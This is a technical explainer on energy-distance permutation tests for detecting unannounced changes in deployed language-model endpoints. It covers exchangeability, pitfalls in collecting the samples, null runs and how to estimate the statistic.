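# Energy-distance permutation tests for detecting changes in a deployed model's outputs, and when exchangeability fails

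## What the test checks and what it assumes

An energy-distance permutation test checks whether two sets of observations come from the same source. For a deployed language model, the observations are the model's responses to a set of prompts, collected once and then again a week or a month later using the same prompts. The tester computes the energy distance, a number that grows with the difference between the two sets of responses. Some difference will appear even if nothing has changed, so the tester estimates how much by randomly shuffling the old and new responses together many times and recomputing the distance each time. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so customers, outside auditors and the company that runs the model can all use it.

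Customers and auditors send queries to the model at an address called an *endpoint*. The term also covers everything behind that address that shapes the response: the model's weights (the numbers set in training), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's text), the serving software and the hardware. For a given prompt and settings, an endpoint produces each possible response with some probability. Those probabilities make up its *output distribution*, and the test checks whether that distribution has changed.

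### How an endpoint changes under an unchanged name

A model's name specifies less than users tend to assume. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists what can change while the name stays the same: the weights, their numerical precision, the tokenizer that cuts text into units, the software that runs the model, caching, the routing of requests between servers, and the hardware. An endpoint can stay up and respond quickly through all of these changes, so the usual health checks don't detect them.

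The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. On August 5, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made this worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, and a compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable next word. Anthropic had not retrained or renamed the models. Its own evaluations did not detect the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the first complaints looked like ordinary user feedback.

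The test's result depends on which endpoint is sampled. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a later run of complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a caching bug and one added line in a system prompt. All three affected the company's coding product and related tools, but not the API, the interface through which programs query the model directly. A test on the API would have correctly found no change.

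A provider can also design a model name to point to different versions over time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's models, including gpt-5-chat-latest, handle users who show signs of delusional thinking. In August 2025, responses from gpt-5-chat-latest contained roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior; in early October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The set-ups differed, since the August conversations came from an earlier benchmark and the October ones from the group's own runs. But a GPT-4o endpoint scored about the same in both set-ups, so a real change in gpt-5-chat-latest is the more likely explanation.

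In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In the best-known task, each model had to say whether a number was prime, for 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average response shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version had stopped writing out the reasoning steps requested in the prompt. Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that were both available at the time, so they measured the effect of an update rather than detecting an unannounced change. They still made the case for continuous monitoring, and later work on endpoint testing regularly starts from their study.

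### Why comparing single responses fails

Sending a model the same prompt a month apart and comparing the two responses does not show whether the model has changed, because language models choose words partly at random. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Turning it down to zero does not reliably remove the variation because, as Leshin and colleagues point out, server load can also alter the computation.

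Suppose an endpoint answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 70% of the time. Two responses from this unchanged endpoint will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If an update lowers the "yes" rate to 50%, a response from before the update and one from after it will disagree 50% of the time. A user who compares only one pair of responses can hardly distinguish these two cases. Repeated sampling makes the change in frequencies visible. With 100 responses from each date, the expected "yes" counts are 70 and 50, and a gap of 20 is about three times the standard deviation expected from chance alone. Exact comparison works even less well for longer texts, because two essays on the same prompt almost never match word for word, so it would signal a change almost every time.

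In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) points out that few studies of changing models report how much an unchanged model varies. Kaplan proposes taking two independent samples from the same model and confirming that the measured difference is about zero. Such a comparison is a *null run*. The closest published precedent that Kaplan found was by Chen and colleagues, who queried the same model version again and got different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. They used a temperature of 0.1, close to the minimum, so disagreement should be more frequent at the higher temperatures common in practice.

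### The null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from a precise claim that the data might contradict, the *null hypothesis*. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the endpoint gave response y to prompt x when the tester collected the first set of responses, and Q(y | x) for the same probability at the time of the second. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\quad P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every response } y \text{ and every prompt } x \text{ in the set.}$$

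In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) write the null hypothesis as π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x), where π(x) is the probability of choosing prompt x. For any prompt that can occur, π(x) cancels, leaving P(y | x) = Q(y | x). The cancellation is valid as long as both samples draw their prompts from the same distribution π.

The null hypothesis is false if the output distributions differ on even one prompt, however small the difference. It covers only the prompts in the set, so an endpoint that has changed only in how it writes Portuguese still satisfies it for a set of English arithmetic questions. The settings must also match, because responses at temperatures 0.7 and 1 come from different distributions even when the endpoint is the same.

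A *two-sample test* is a procedure for judging whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. It reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, which here is the energy distance. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the endpoint is unchanged. The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a threshold fixed beforehand, commonly 0.05.

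The test's *false positive rate* is how often it rejects when nothing has changed. With a valid p-value and a threshold of 0.05, that rate is at most 5%, so a hundred separate comparisons of unchanged endpoints should produce about five false alarms or fewer. *Power* is how often the test rejects when a given change has occurred, and it depends on the change, the prompts and the number of responses. Gao and colleagues estimated power by simulation, drawing samples a hundred times from pairs of models they knew to differ and counting the rejections.

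The energy distance requires a measure of how far apart two observations are. For two text responses, this is the distance between their *embeddings*, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the texts. A separate model typically computes the embeddings, and texts with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together.

### Exchangeability

The p-value comes from shuffling, and shuffling is legitimate only under a condition called *exchangeability*: reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the formal version. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the indices 1 to n,

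$$(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as".

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If two cards are dealt from a well-shuffled deck, then before anyone looks, the second card is as likely to be an ace as the first, 4 in 52, and "ace, then king" has the same probability as "king, then ace". The cards are exchangeable but not independent, because once the first card turns out to be an ace, the chance of a second ace drops to 3 in 51. Putting the first card back and reshuffling before the second draw would make them independent, and they would still be exchangeable, because observations that are independent and share one distribution are always exchangeable.

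If the responses are exchangeable, every way of dividing them into "reference" and "new" was equally likely, so the observed statistic should look typical of the statistics that relabelling produces. If they are not exchangeable even when the endpoint is unchanged, relabelling does not show how the statistic varies without a change, so an extreme value is no longer evidence that the endpoint changed.

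Given the condition, the guarantee is strong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the permutation p-value satisfies

$$\Pr(p \le \tau) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } \tau \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

whatever the test statistic and however few the observations. Nothing about the shape of the distribution enters, which suits language models, since nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of their responses.

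Angelopoulos and colleagues present the permutation test as a test of exchangeability, so a small p-value is evidence against exchangeability. It is evidence against P = Q only if nothing but a change in the endpoint could have broken exchangeability. That is a reasonable assumption for responses to the same prompt, which share one distribution under the null hypothesis and are exchangeable if the tester has also collected them independently. Responses to different prompts, such as an answer to "Is 17077 prime?" and a limerick about a cat, are not exchangeable. The shuffling therefore has to stay within each prompt, and two samples with different prompt pools can yield a tiny p-value even when the endpoint has not changed.

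The independence assumption can also fail. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a faulty server had handled a request, the same server tended to handle the follow-ups. If a tester's first sample came entirely from one server and the second entirely from another, the responses would be more alike within each sample than across samples. The test would then tend to reject, even if the endpoint's overall mix of servers was the same on both dates.

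### The procedure in five steps

1. **Collect.** Send each prompt in a fixed set to the endpoint several times and store the responses as the *reference sample*. Later, send the same prompts under the same settings and store the *new sample*.
2. **Measure.** Turn every response into an embedding, compute the energy distance between the two samples for each prompt, and add up the results.
3. **Calibrate.** Shuffle the labels "reference" and "new" among the responses to each prompt, recompute the total, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of totals at least as large as the observed one, with the observed total included in the count.
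4. **Repeat.** Run the comparison on a schedule, under a rule that keeps false alarms rare over the whole series and not just in each test.
5. **Interpret.** After a rejection, work out what kind of change could have caused it and whether it matters for the use at hand.

Leshin and colleagues' system, Stability Monitor, runs this loop against commercial endpoints, typically every few hours, with 800 very short requests each time. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

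Step 1 is not always possible as written. An auditor may have only old logs and no way to resend the prompts under the old conditions. The auditor then has to account for the difference in prompts before step 3 can give a usable p-value.

### Three questions that people confuse

The null hypothesis is that the model has not changed, where "model" means the whole endpoint. New weights or a faulty router can make the hypothesis false.

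Whether the prompts have changed is a question about π, not P or Q. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives mostly questions about delivery in December and mostly questions about refunds in January. Its responses in the two months will differ a great deal, and a comparison of all December responses with all January responses will detect the difference, even if the endpoint handles every question exactly as before.

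The energy distance can't show whether quality has fallen, because it includes no standard for a good response. Chen and colleagues measured change separately from quality by reporting both accuracy and how often the two versions' final answers differed. When GPT-3.5 had to count numbers with a certain arithmetical property, 77.2% of its final answers changed between March and June, while its accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%. Their prime-number result also depends on the mix of questions. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it would score about 50% on a set split evenly between primes and composites, and close to 100% on composites alone.

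Steady quality scores also do not show that an endpoint is unchanged. Gao and colleagues, whose own test found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints differed from the published weights, object that accuracy audits usually have the model pick its most probable next word every time. Such an audit can confirm that the most probable word has not changed, but it provides little information about the rest of the distribution, from which most users' responses come.

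## Collecting the reference and new responses

If the tester collects the two samples in different ways, the test can report a change in an unchanged endpoint, even when every prompt is identical. Within-prompt permutation treats the old and new responses to a prompt as interchangeable, so their collection should differ only in date. The tester has to ensure this when sending the requests, because other differences are hard to correct afterwards.

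### The basic design

Both samples need the same limit on response length, as well as the same prompts and settings, and every request should start a new conversation. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each with a short Wikipedia passage in one of five languages for the model to continue. They collected an average of ten responses per prompt at temperature 1 and cut each off at 50 tokens (words or word fragments). With that much data, their best test had a median power of 77.4% against models they had watermarked or run at lower numerical precision.

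The wording of the prompts has to be identical in both samples. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, reworded one sentence in each of 919 medical exam questions without changing the meaning, and the model's answer changed on 14.1% of them. Some of those changes may be sampling noise, but a tester who edits a prompt between the two samples can no longer attribute a difference to the endpoint. A template that inserts today's date into the prompt causes the same problem.

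Settings need the same care. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, compared temperatures across 93 endpoints and found that many behave differently at exactly 0 than just above it, for reasons that remain unclear. The reasoning setting can matter even more. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest were indistinguishable from a control model's, but with reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. If the tester leaves such a setting unspecified, the test also covers the provider's default, which the tester may or may not want.

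For each request, the tester should store the raw response, the time, its position in the sending order, the settings, the number of retries and the reason the response ended (a natural stop, the length limit, an error or a content filter). The tester should also store any version or provider name the API returns. Most of the failures described below show up in this log, but the tester can't distinguish them from a real change using the energy distance alone.

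### More prompts or more responses per prompt

The practical minimum is two responses per prompt in each sample. With only one old and one new response to each prompt, swapping the labels leaves the distance between them unchanged, so every relabelling gives the same total and the p-value is always 1.

Beyond that, the tester has to divide a budget. Suppose there are m prompts with n responses each in both samples, and a small change in the endpoint produces an average energy distance of D per prompt. Chance variation in one prompt's energy distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Over m prompts, the total signal grows with m and the total noise with √m, so

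$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{mD}{\sqrt{m}\,(c/n)} = \frac{D}{c}\, n\sqrt{m},$$

where c depends on how much the responses vary. Doubling the responses per prompt doubles this ratio, while doubling the number of prompts raises it by only 41%. If every prompt reacted equally to every change, the best use of a fixed budget would be a single prompt sampled many times.

But a change doesn't affect all prompts equally. If it affects one prompt in five, a single randomly chosen prompt misses it 80% of the time. The chance that every prompt misses it falls to 33% with five prompts and 0.4% with 25. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, tested their method, B3IT, on models they had altered slightly. Five prompts with ten responses each outperformed one prompt with 50 responses, at the same cost. They settled on five prompts,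 with 50 reference responses and three new responses per prompt. A larger reference sample makes sense for repeated monitoring because the tester collects it only once. Five prompts may be too few for other methods, however, since B3IT relies on prompts that are unusually sensitive to small changes.

Extra prompts help only if the model's responses to some of them have changed. Adding 75 unaffected prompts to 25 affected ones doubles the noise and adds no signal. Kaplan had a similar problem in a preliminary study, where an overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not move although two of the seven had clearly shifted. The list should therefore cover the uses that matter to the tester and include few other prompts.

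Adding prompts also improves precision more than better scoring does. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), an AI model rated responses on a seven-point scale. With 220 prompts, the average difference between two versions of a model was uncertain by about ±0.11 points, and Kaplan calculated that narrowing this to ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts. The rating model's inconsistency accounted for only 8 to 12% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the tested model, which wrote a different response each time.

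### How collection can break exchangeability

The table lists six ways in which identical prompts can still produce samples that are not exchangeable.

| Problem | Effect on false positives | How it shows | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cache returns stored responses | More if each sample has its own stored copy, fewer if they share one | Long responses that match word for word; very fast replies | Switch off response caching, including in the tester's own software |
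| Server load differs between samples | More, mainly near temperature 0 | Rejections that follow the time of day | Interleaving, or sessions at matching hours |
| The samples come from different servers | More | Sessions close together in time differ from each other | Separate connections, random order, several sessions, a fixed provider |
| Rules for retries or refusals differ | More | Different counts of missing or retried responses | One written rule for both samples; refusals kept as responses |
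| The parser or embedding model has changed | More, often close to 100% | Old responses get new vectors when embedded again | Raw text kept, then both samples parsed and embedded together |
| One burst is compared with several days | More | The reference responses vary less than the new ones | The same schedule of sessions for both samples |

Suppose a cache stores the first answer from the endpoint that says "yes" 70% of the time, and returns it for every repeat of the request. Ten reference responses are ten copies of one draw. If the cache expires before the second collection, the ten new responses are copies of another draw. The two draws differ 42% of the time, and when they do, every reference response differs from every new one and the p-value is tiny. The false positive rate for this prompt is therefore 42% instead of 5%, and with 25 such prompts at least one false alarm is practically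 certain. If the cache never expires, the new responses are copies of the old ones, and the test will not reject even after a real change.

Many servers also store their intermediate calculations for a prompt to save time. Reusing them does not copy earlier responses, because the model still draws each response afresh. But it can slightly alter the arithmetic, as can the load on the server.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) is the standard account of how server load can change a model's outputs. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. For efficiency, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software divides long sums among processor cores.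 Other users' traffic can therefore change the last digits of the probabilities used to generate a response. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text can then differ.

Repeating the same computation on the same batch gives identical results in the calculations that produce responses. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects engineers' usual earlier explanation for these calculations, that processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem and describes a fix for SGLang, a widely used serving program.

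To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. With a 50-token limit, the original responses would also have been identical.

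Variation from load does no harm if it is similar in both samples, because it is then part of the output distribution. It becomes a problem when the tester collects the reference sample on a quiet night and the new sample at midday, and the size of the problem depends on the temperature. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) recorded the logarithms of GPT-4.1's next-token probabilities for a one-letter prompt over two weeks, and found that they fluctuated around stable averages. They considered this variation far smaller than the randomness of sampling at temperatures above 0. A tester who works at temperature 0.7 or 1 can therefore worry less about load than one who works at 0.

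Differences between servers can be larger, since servers may run different hardware or software. Suppose an endpoint always divides its traffic equally between two servers, one that answers "yes" 64% of the time and one that does so 76% of the time. If the router assigns each request at random, both samples have an expected "yes" rate of 70% and exchangeability holds. If it instead picks one server at random for all 100 reference requests and independently picks one for all 100 new requests, the samples come from different servers half the time. A test at the 5% level detects the 12-point gap in somewhat under half of those cases. The false positive rate is then about 20 to 25%, although the endpoint as a whole has not changed.

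In most of Kaplan's comparisons, the original model and its fine-tuned versions ran together on a single server. Some comparisons had to run on separate server instances, where the unmodified model's aligned rate varied by up to about 3 percentage points, so Kaplan did not count differences of that size as drift.

If both sources can be run at the same time, the tester can *interleave* them by mixing the requests to the two in random order, so that each gets the same hours and the same conditions. This works for comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy, or two dated versions that are both still available, but not for comparing an endpoint with its own past. In that case, the best substitute is to collect each sample in several sessions, on different days and at matching hours, with the prompts in random order. If the tester instead sends all ten copies of one prompt together, they may all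 reach the same server, or even the same batch.

Collecting the reference sample over several sessions on different days also captures how the endpoint varies from day to day. A thousand responses from one afternoon contain hardly any information about that variation, so new responses spread over a week will include conditions that the reference sample lacks. The tester can check for day-to-day variation by comparing the reference sessions with each other before collecting any new responses.

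Some endpoints' outputs may never stabilize. When Leshin and colleagues monitored several providers of the same Kimi model in November 2025, nearly every new sample from DeepInfra triggered a change alert, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. The researchers acknowledge that mixed hardware and varying batches can make it hard to distinguish a change from constant instability. A customer can't easily tell whether such a provider keeps changing its system or sends requests to a fixed but varied set of machines.

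Retries are harmless when their cause is unrelated to the response. During B3IT's monitoring, for example, Chauvin and colleagues sometimes exceeded a gateway's request limit, and their software waited and tried again. But retries distort the sample when a response's content determines whether it is kept. Suppose an endpoint refuses a prompt 20% of the time. If the tester's old script stored refusals and the new one repeats the request until it gets an answer, the recorded refusal rate falls from 20% to zero even though the endpoint hasn't changed. Timeouts can have a similar effect, since a busy server is most likely to exceed the time limit on long responses.

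Dropping refusals from both samples avoids the false alarm, but then a rise in refusals from 20% to 60% can go undetected. Treating a refusal like any other response is usually better. Kaplan's reasoning model sometimes used up its token allowance without answering. When it did, Kaplan asked again up to three times and reported how often this happened separately from the scores.

A changed parser or embedding model can shift every new vector at once, and parsers are easy to overlook. For example, B3IT compares the first word of each API reply, and for reasoning models it takes that word from the reasoning text, if the API returns any. If a provider started hiding the reasoning, the same parser would take the first word of the final answer instead. The API's output would have changed, but the tester could easily mistake this for a change in the model. Testers can correct for changes in their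 own software by keeping the raw text and reprocessing both samples in one run with the same versions.

### Prompts chosen from the reference responses

Testers often want prompts that produce varied responses, because a prompt that always gets the same answer provides little information. They can find them by trying many candidates and keeping those whose responses vary, but they can't reuse the responses from this selection as the reference sample.

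Suppose a candidate prompt gets answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time. The tester draws three responses and keeps the prompt if they are not all the same, which happens 27% of the time. In the sets that pass, 37% of the responses are B, because the selection rejects every set of three A's. New responses will be B only 10% of the time. Over many such prompts, the test will find a large difference that comes entirely from the selection.

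Collecting a fresh reference sample after the prompt list is final solves the problem. Neither sample then includes responses used to choose the prompts, so the two are exchangeable if the endpoint has not changed. In B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues sample each candidate prompt three times, keep those that gave more than one answer (their "border inputs"), and then sample them another 50 times for the reference. The amount of extra sampling is small because only the selected prompts need it.

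The same rule applies to removing prompts. A tester who drops prompts because their reference responses look odd needs to sample reference responses for the remaining prompts again. Choosing prompts by topic, or by how another model responds to them, does not cause this selection bias.

Picking a measure because it first showed a large difference also exaggerates the difference. In Kaplan's preliminary run, harmful fine-tuning reduced the rate of aligned answers on self-interest questions by about 18 points, which was one reason for studying that behavior further. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment, and the drop on those was 12 points. The preliminary estimate was imprecise, so chance alone could explain the smaller drop, but some shrinkage is normal after this kind of selection.

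### Null runs

A null run checks the whole procedure only if the tester collects both samples exactly as in a real comparison. The proportion of rejections over many such runs estimates the false positive rate.

In 100 independent null runs at the 5% level, the number of rejections follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The number falls between 1 and 10 about 98% of the time. Eleven or more rejections would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so they suggest that something in the collection or analysis has broken exchangeability. Zero rejections is even rarer if the true rate is exactly 5%. It can point to a shared cache or to a test with less power than it could have, though it doesn't make the test invalid.

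With 100 null runs, a count within the range is only weak evidence that the false positive rate is 5%. If the true rate were 10%, double the intended level, 100 runs would still produce ten or fewer rejections 58% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the range compatible with a 5% rate narrows to roughly 37 to 64, and a true rate of 10% would be obvious. The binomial range also applies only if the runs are independent. Ten samples can form 45 pairs, but those pairs are not independent because they share data. One hundred independent runs need 200 samples, which takes 50,000 requests if each sample has 25 prompts and ten responses per prompt.

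Randomly splitting one stored collection in half makes the halves exchangeable by construction, even if something went wrong during collection. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues compared each original model with itself 1,000 times by drawing from a stored set of 10,000 outputs per prompt. This is an efficient way to learn how a statistic varies and to find errors in code, but it can't reveal differences between responses collected on different days. To detect those, the tester must collect the two samples in a null run as far apart in time as those in a real comparison. A longer gap also makes a real change to the model more likely, so a model on the tester's own hardware is a useful second check.

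Null results from one set-up do not carry over to another. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Their paper is mainly about applying item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to such benchmarks, but they also asked endpoints the same questions repeatedly at temperature 0 and counted how often an endpoint's scored results disagreed with its own earlier ones. The median disagreement was 2.8% on one benchmark, where a classifier scored the responses. It was 25% on another, where an automatic scorer rated responses by their similarity to reference answers and small changes in wording could push a response across the pass mark. They conclude that a tester has to measure self-disagreement with the same questions and scoring method as the real comparison.

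One endpoint's responses disagreed with its responses from two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions in the second benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare this rate with a null of 2.0%, obtained by resampling, and infer that the endpoint's behavior had changed. The rate would look far less remarkable next to the 25% median for the same benchmark and scorer.

The data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also include two model names that a null comparison could not separate. Answers from the two names differed on 8.0 to 9.4% of questions, while repeated answers from the same name differed on 10.0 to 10.2%. They suggest that both names probably lead to the same weights. Without the same-name figures, a tester could have taken the difference between the names as evidence of two models.

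Kaplan's two 2026 papers contain the most explicit null tests. In the October paper, on changes in behavior, each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged 0.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 configurations on self-interest, 1 of 40 on accepting human oversight and none of 40 on refusing harmful requests. If the 120 comparisons were independent, about six intervals would exclude zero by chance on average, and three or fewer would do so about one time in seven.

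The September paper, on methods for running models more cheaply, includes two kinds of null test. For the first, Kaplan drew two responses to each of 220 prompts from the same unmodified model. The second set of responses scored 0.05 points lower on the seven-point scale (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08). Because the two sets are exchangeable, the expected difference is zero even if the rating model is biased. These tests compare average scores, but two sets of responses with the same average could still differ in wording or variety, so a tester who uses the energy distance needs null runs that use it too.

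The second null test used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. Under the strict version of the rule, the output distribution is the same as the full model's apart from rounding, so any larger difference points to a software error. During development, this check exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. In the final runs, the difference was +0.05 for a Qwen model and −0.14 for a Llama model, whose interval (−0.27 to −0.01) just excluded zero. The loss was concentrated in hard problems, where the responses averaged 1,185 tokens instead of 874. This makes chance a less convincing explanation, although one such result among several 95% intervals would not be surprising. Kaplan did not find the cause.

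Null runs do not check power. A faulty script that gave every response the same embedding would never reject, so it would pass them. The tester also needs a *positive control*, a comparison in which something is known to have changed. Kaplan used two versions of the Qwen model that skip some of its layers. In earlier measurements, these versions had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points. The new measurements detected both losses, at 1.07 and 1.67 points.

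## Computing the energy distance between two sets of responses

After collecting both samples, the tester turns every response into a vector and computes one number per prompt from the distances between the vectors. Let X and X′ be two independent reference responses to a prompt, and Y and Y′ two independent new ones. The energy distance is

$$D^2 = 2\,E\|X-Y\| - E\|X-X'\| - E\|Y-Y'\|,$$

where E stands for the average over all responses the endpoint could give and ‖X − Y‖ is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two vectors.

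The cross distance, E‖X − Y‖, is the average distance between a reference response and a new response. It is usually well above zero even for an unchanged endpoint, because responses vary. The within distances, E‖X − X′‖ and E‖Y − Y′‖, measure that variation in each sample. If the endpoint has not changed, all three averages are equal, so twice the cross distance minus the two within distances is zero.

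Let the distance between two answers be 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. For the endpoint that answers "yes" 70% of the time before an update and 50% afterwards, the average distance is 0.50 between a reference answer and a new one, 0.42 between two reference answers and 0.50 between two new ones. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.50 − 0.42 − 0.50 = 0.08. For any set of categories, the energy distance computed this way equals the sum of the squared changes in their frequencies, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

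Gábor Székely introduced the energy distance in the 1980s and named it by analogy with Newton's potential energy. Székely and Maria Rizzo used it for a two-sample permutation test in *Testing for Equal Distributions in High Dimension* (2004), and Baringhaus and Franz independently proposed the same distance that year. According to Chaibub Neto's *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem* (2024), the 2004 test was meant for gene-expression data, with thousands of variables and only a few samples. Sets of embedded responses similarly have many dimensions and relatively few samples. Székely and Rizzo's *Energy Statistics* (2013) covers the wider family of methods, and Stone's *PTED* (2026) provides the 2004 test as a Python package.

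### Why it is zero only when the distributions match

The reason is easiest to follow when each response is a single number. Write F(t) and G(t) for the probabilities that X and Y are at most t. The distance |X − Y| is the length of the interval between the two numbers, so its average is the total, over all points t, of the probability that t falls between them. For X and Y, that probability is F(1 − G) + G(1 − F). For X and X′ it is 2F(1 − F), and for Y and Y′ it is 2G(1 − G). Putting these into the definition gives

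$$D^2 = 2\int \big(F(t)-G(t)\big)^2\,dt.$$

A square is never negative, so the integral is zero only if F and G are the same, which means that the distributions match.

For vectors, the argument uses projections. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is proportional to the gap between their projections onto a line, averaged over all directions. D² is therefore proportional to the one-dimensional energy distance between the projected distributions, averaged in the same way. If D² is zero, the two distributions have the same projection in every direction, so they are identical by the Cramér-Wold theorem.

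The proof requires finite first moments, meaning the average length of the vectors is finite. Otherwise the formula could subtract infinity from infinity. Embeddings satisfy this condition because their lengths are bounded.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of distance. Some programs offer the L1 or "city-block" distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate. D² then becomes a sum of one-dimensional energy distances, one per coordinate, and misses changes in how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the reference responses are (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, and the new ones are (0, 1) and (1, 0), equally often. The two samples have no response in common, but D² is zero with the L1 distance and 0.59 with the Euclidean distance.

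### Estimating it from samples

In practice, the tester has n_x reference responses x₁, x₂, … and n_y new responses y₁, y₂, …, and replaces each average in the definition with an average over pairs:

$$\hat D^2 = \frac{2}{n_x n_y}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-y_j\| - \frac{2}{n_x(n_x-1)}\sum_{i<k}\|x_i-x_k\| - \frac{2}{n_y(n_y-1)}\sum_{j<l}\|y_j-y_l\|.$$

This version leaves out self-pairs, which match a response with itself. It is *unbiased*, which means that its average over repeated samples is the true D². The other common version keeps the self-pairs and divides by n_x² and n_y² instead. Self-pairs have distance zero, so they lower the average within-set distances and raise the estimate.

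If the reference sample is {0, 1, 2} and the new sample is {4, 5, 6}, the nine cross distances are 4, 5, 6, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 4. The distances within each sample are 1, 1 and 2, with a mean of 4/3. The unbiased estimate is 2 × 4 − 4/3 − 4/3 = 16/3, or about 5.33. Including each response's zero distance to itself lowers each within-sample mean to 8/9 and raises the estimate to 56/9, or about 6.22.

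The unbiased estimate can be negative, although the true D² cannot. For an unchanged endpoint the true value is zero, so estimates that vary around it must sometimes fall below zero. If both samples are {0, 1, 2}, the cross mean is 8/9, since three of the nine cross distances are zero, while the within means are still 4/3. The estimate is then 16/9 − 8/3 = −8/9. The version with self-pairs gives exactly 0 here. It is never negative because it treats each sample as a complete distribution and computes the true energy distance between the two, but it is biased upward. If responses from an unchanged endpoint are 0.5 apart on average, ten responses in each sample give an average estimate of 0.1 instead of 0.

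Published work uses both versions. Stone leaves out the self-pairs, while Chaibub Neto keeps them. Leshin and colleagues use the unbiased version and note that comparing a provider with itself can give a slightly negative value, so a negative value is not a sign of a bug. Raw values from different programs may not be comparable, because the programs may use different versions.

If every prompt has the same number of responses in both samples, the choice does not affect the p-value. Relabelling does not change the total of all pairwise distances, so when the sum of the cross distances rises, the sum of the within distances falls by the same amount. Both versions therefore rank the relabellings in the same order. With unequal samples, such as 50 reference responses and three new ones, the rankings can differ. Either version is valid as long as the tester uses it for the observed labels and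 for every relabelling.

A single extreme response has almost no effect on the unbiased estimate. Suppose one of ten new responses is gibberish and lies a very large distance R from all the others. It adds R/10 to the mean cross distance, and so 2R/10 to the estimate. But it also adds 2R/10 to the mean distance within the new sample, which is subtracted, so the two cancel. This explains why none of the two-sample tests compared in *PTED* rejected because of one outlier, however far away it was, a result Stone describes as initially surprising. The result is reasonable, since an unchanged endpoint might occasionally produce gibberish that the reference sample missed. If two of the ten responses are gibberish and similar to each other, the terms no longer cancel, and the estimate rises by about 0.04R.

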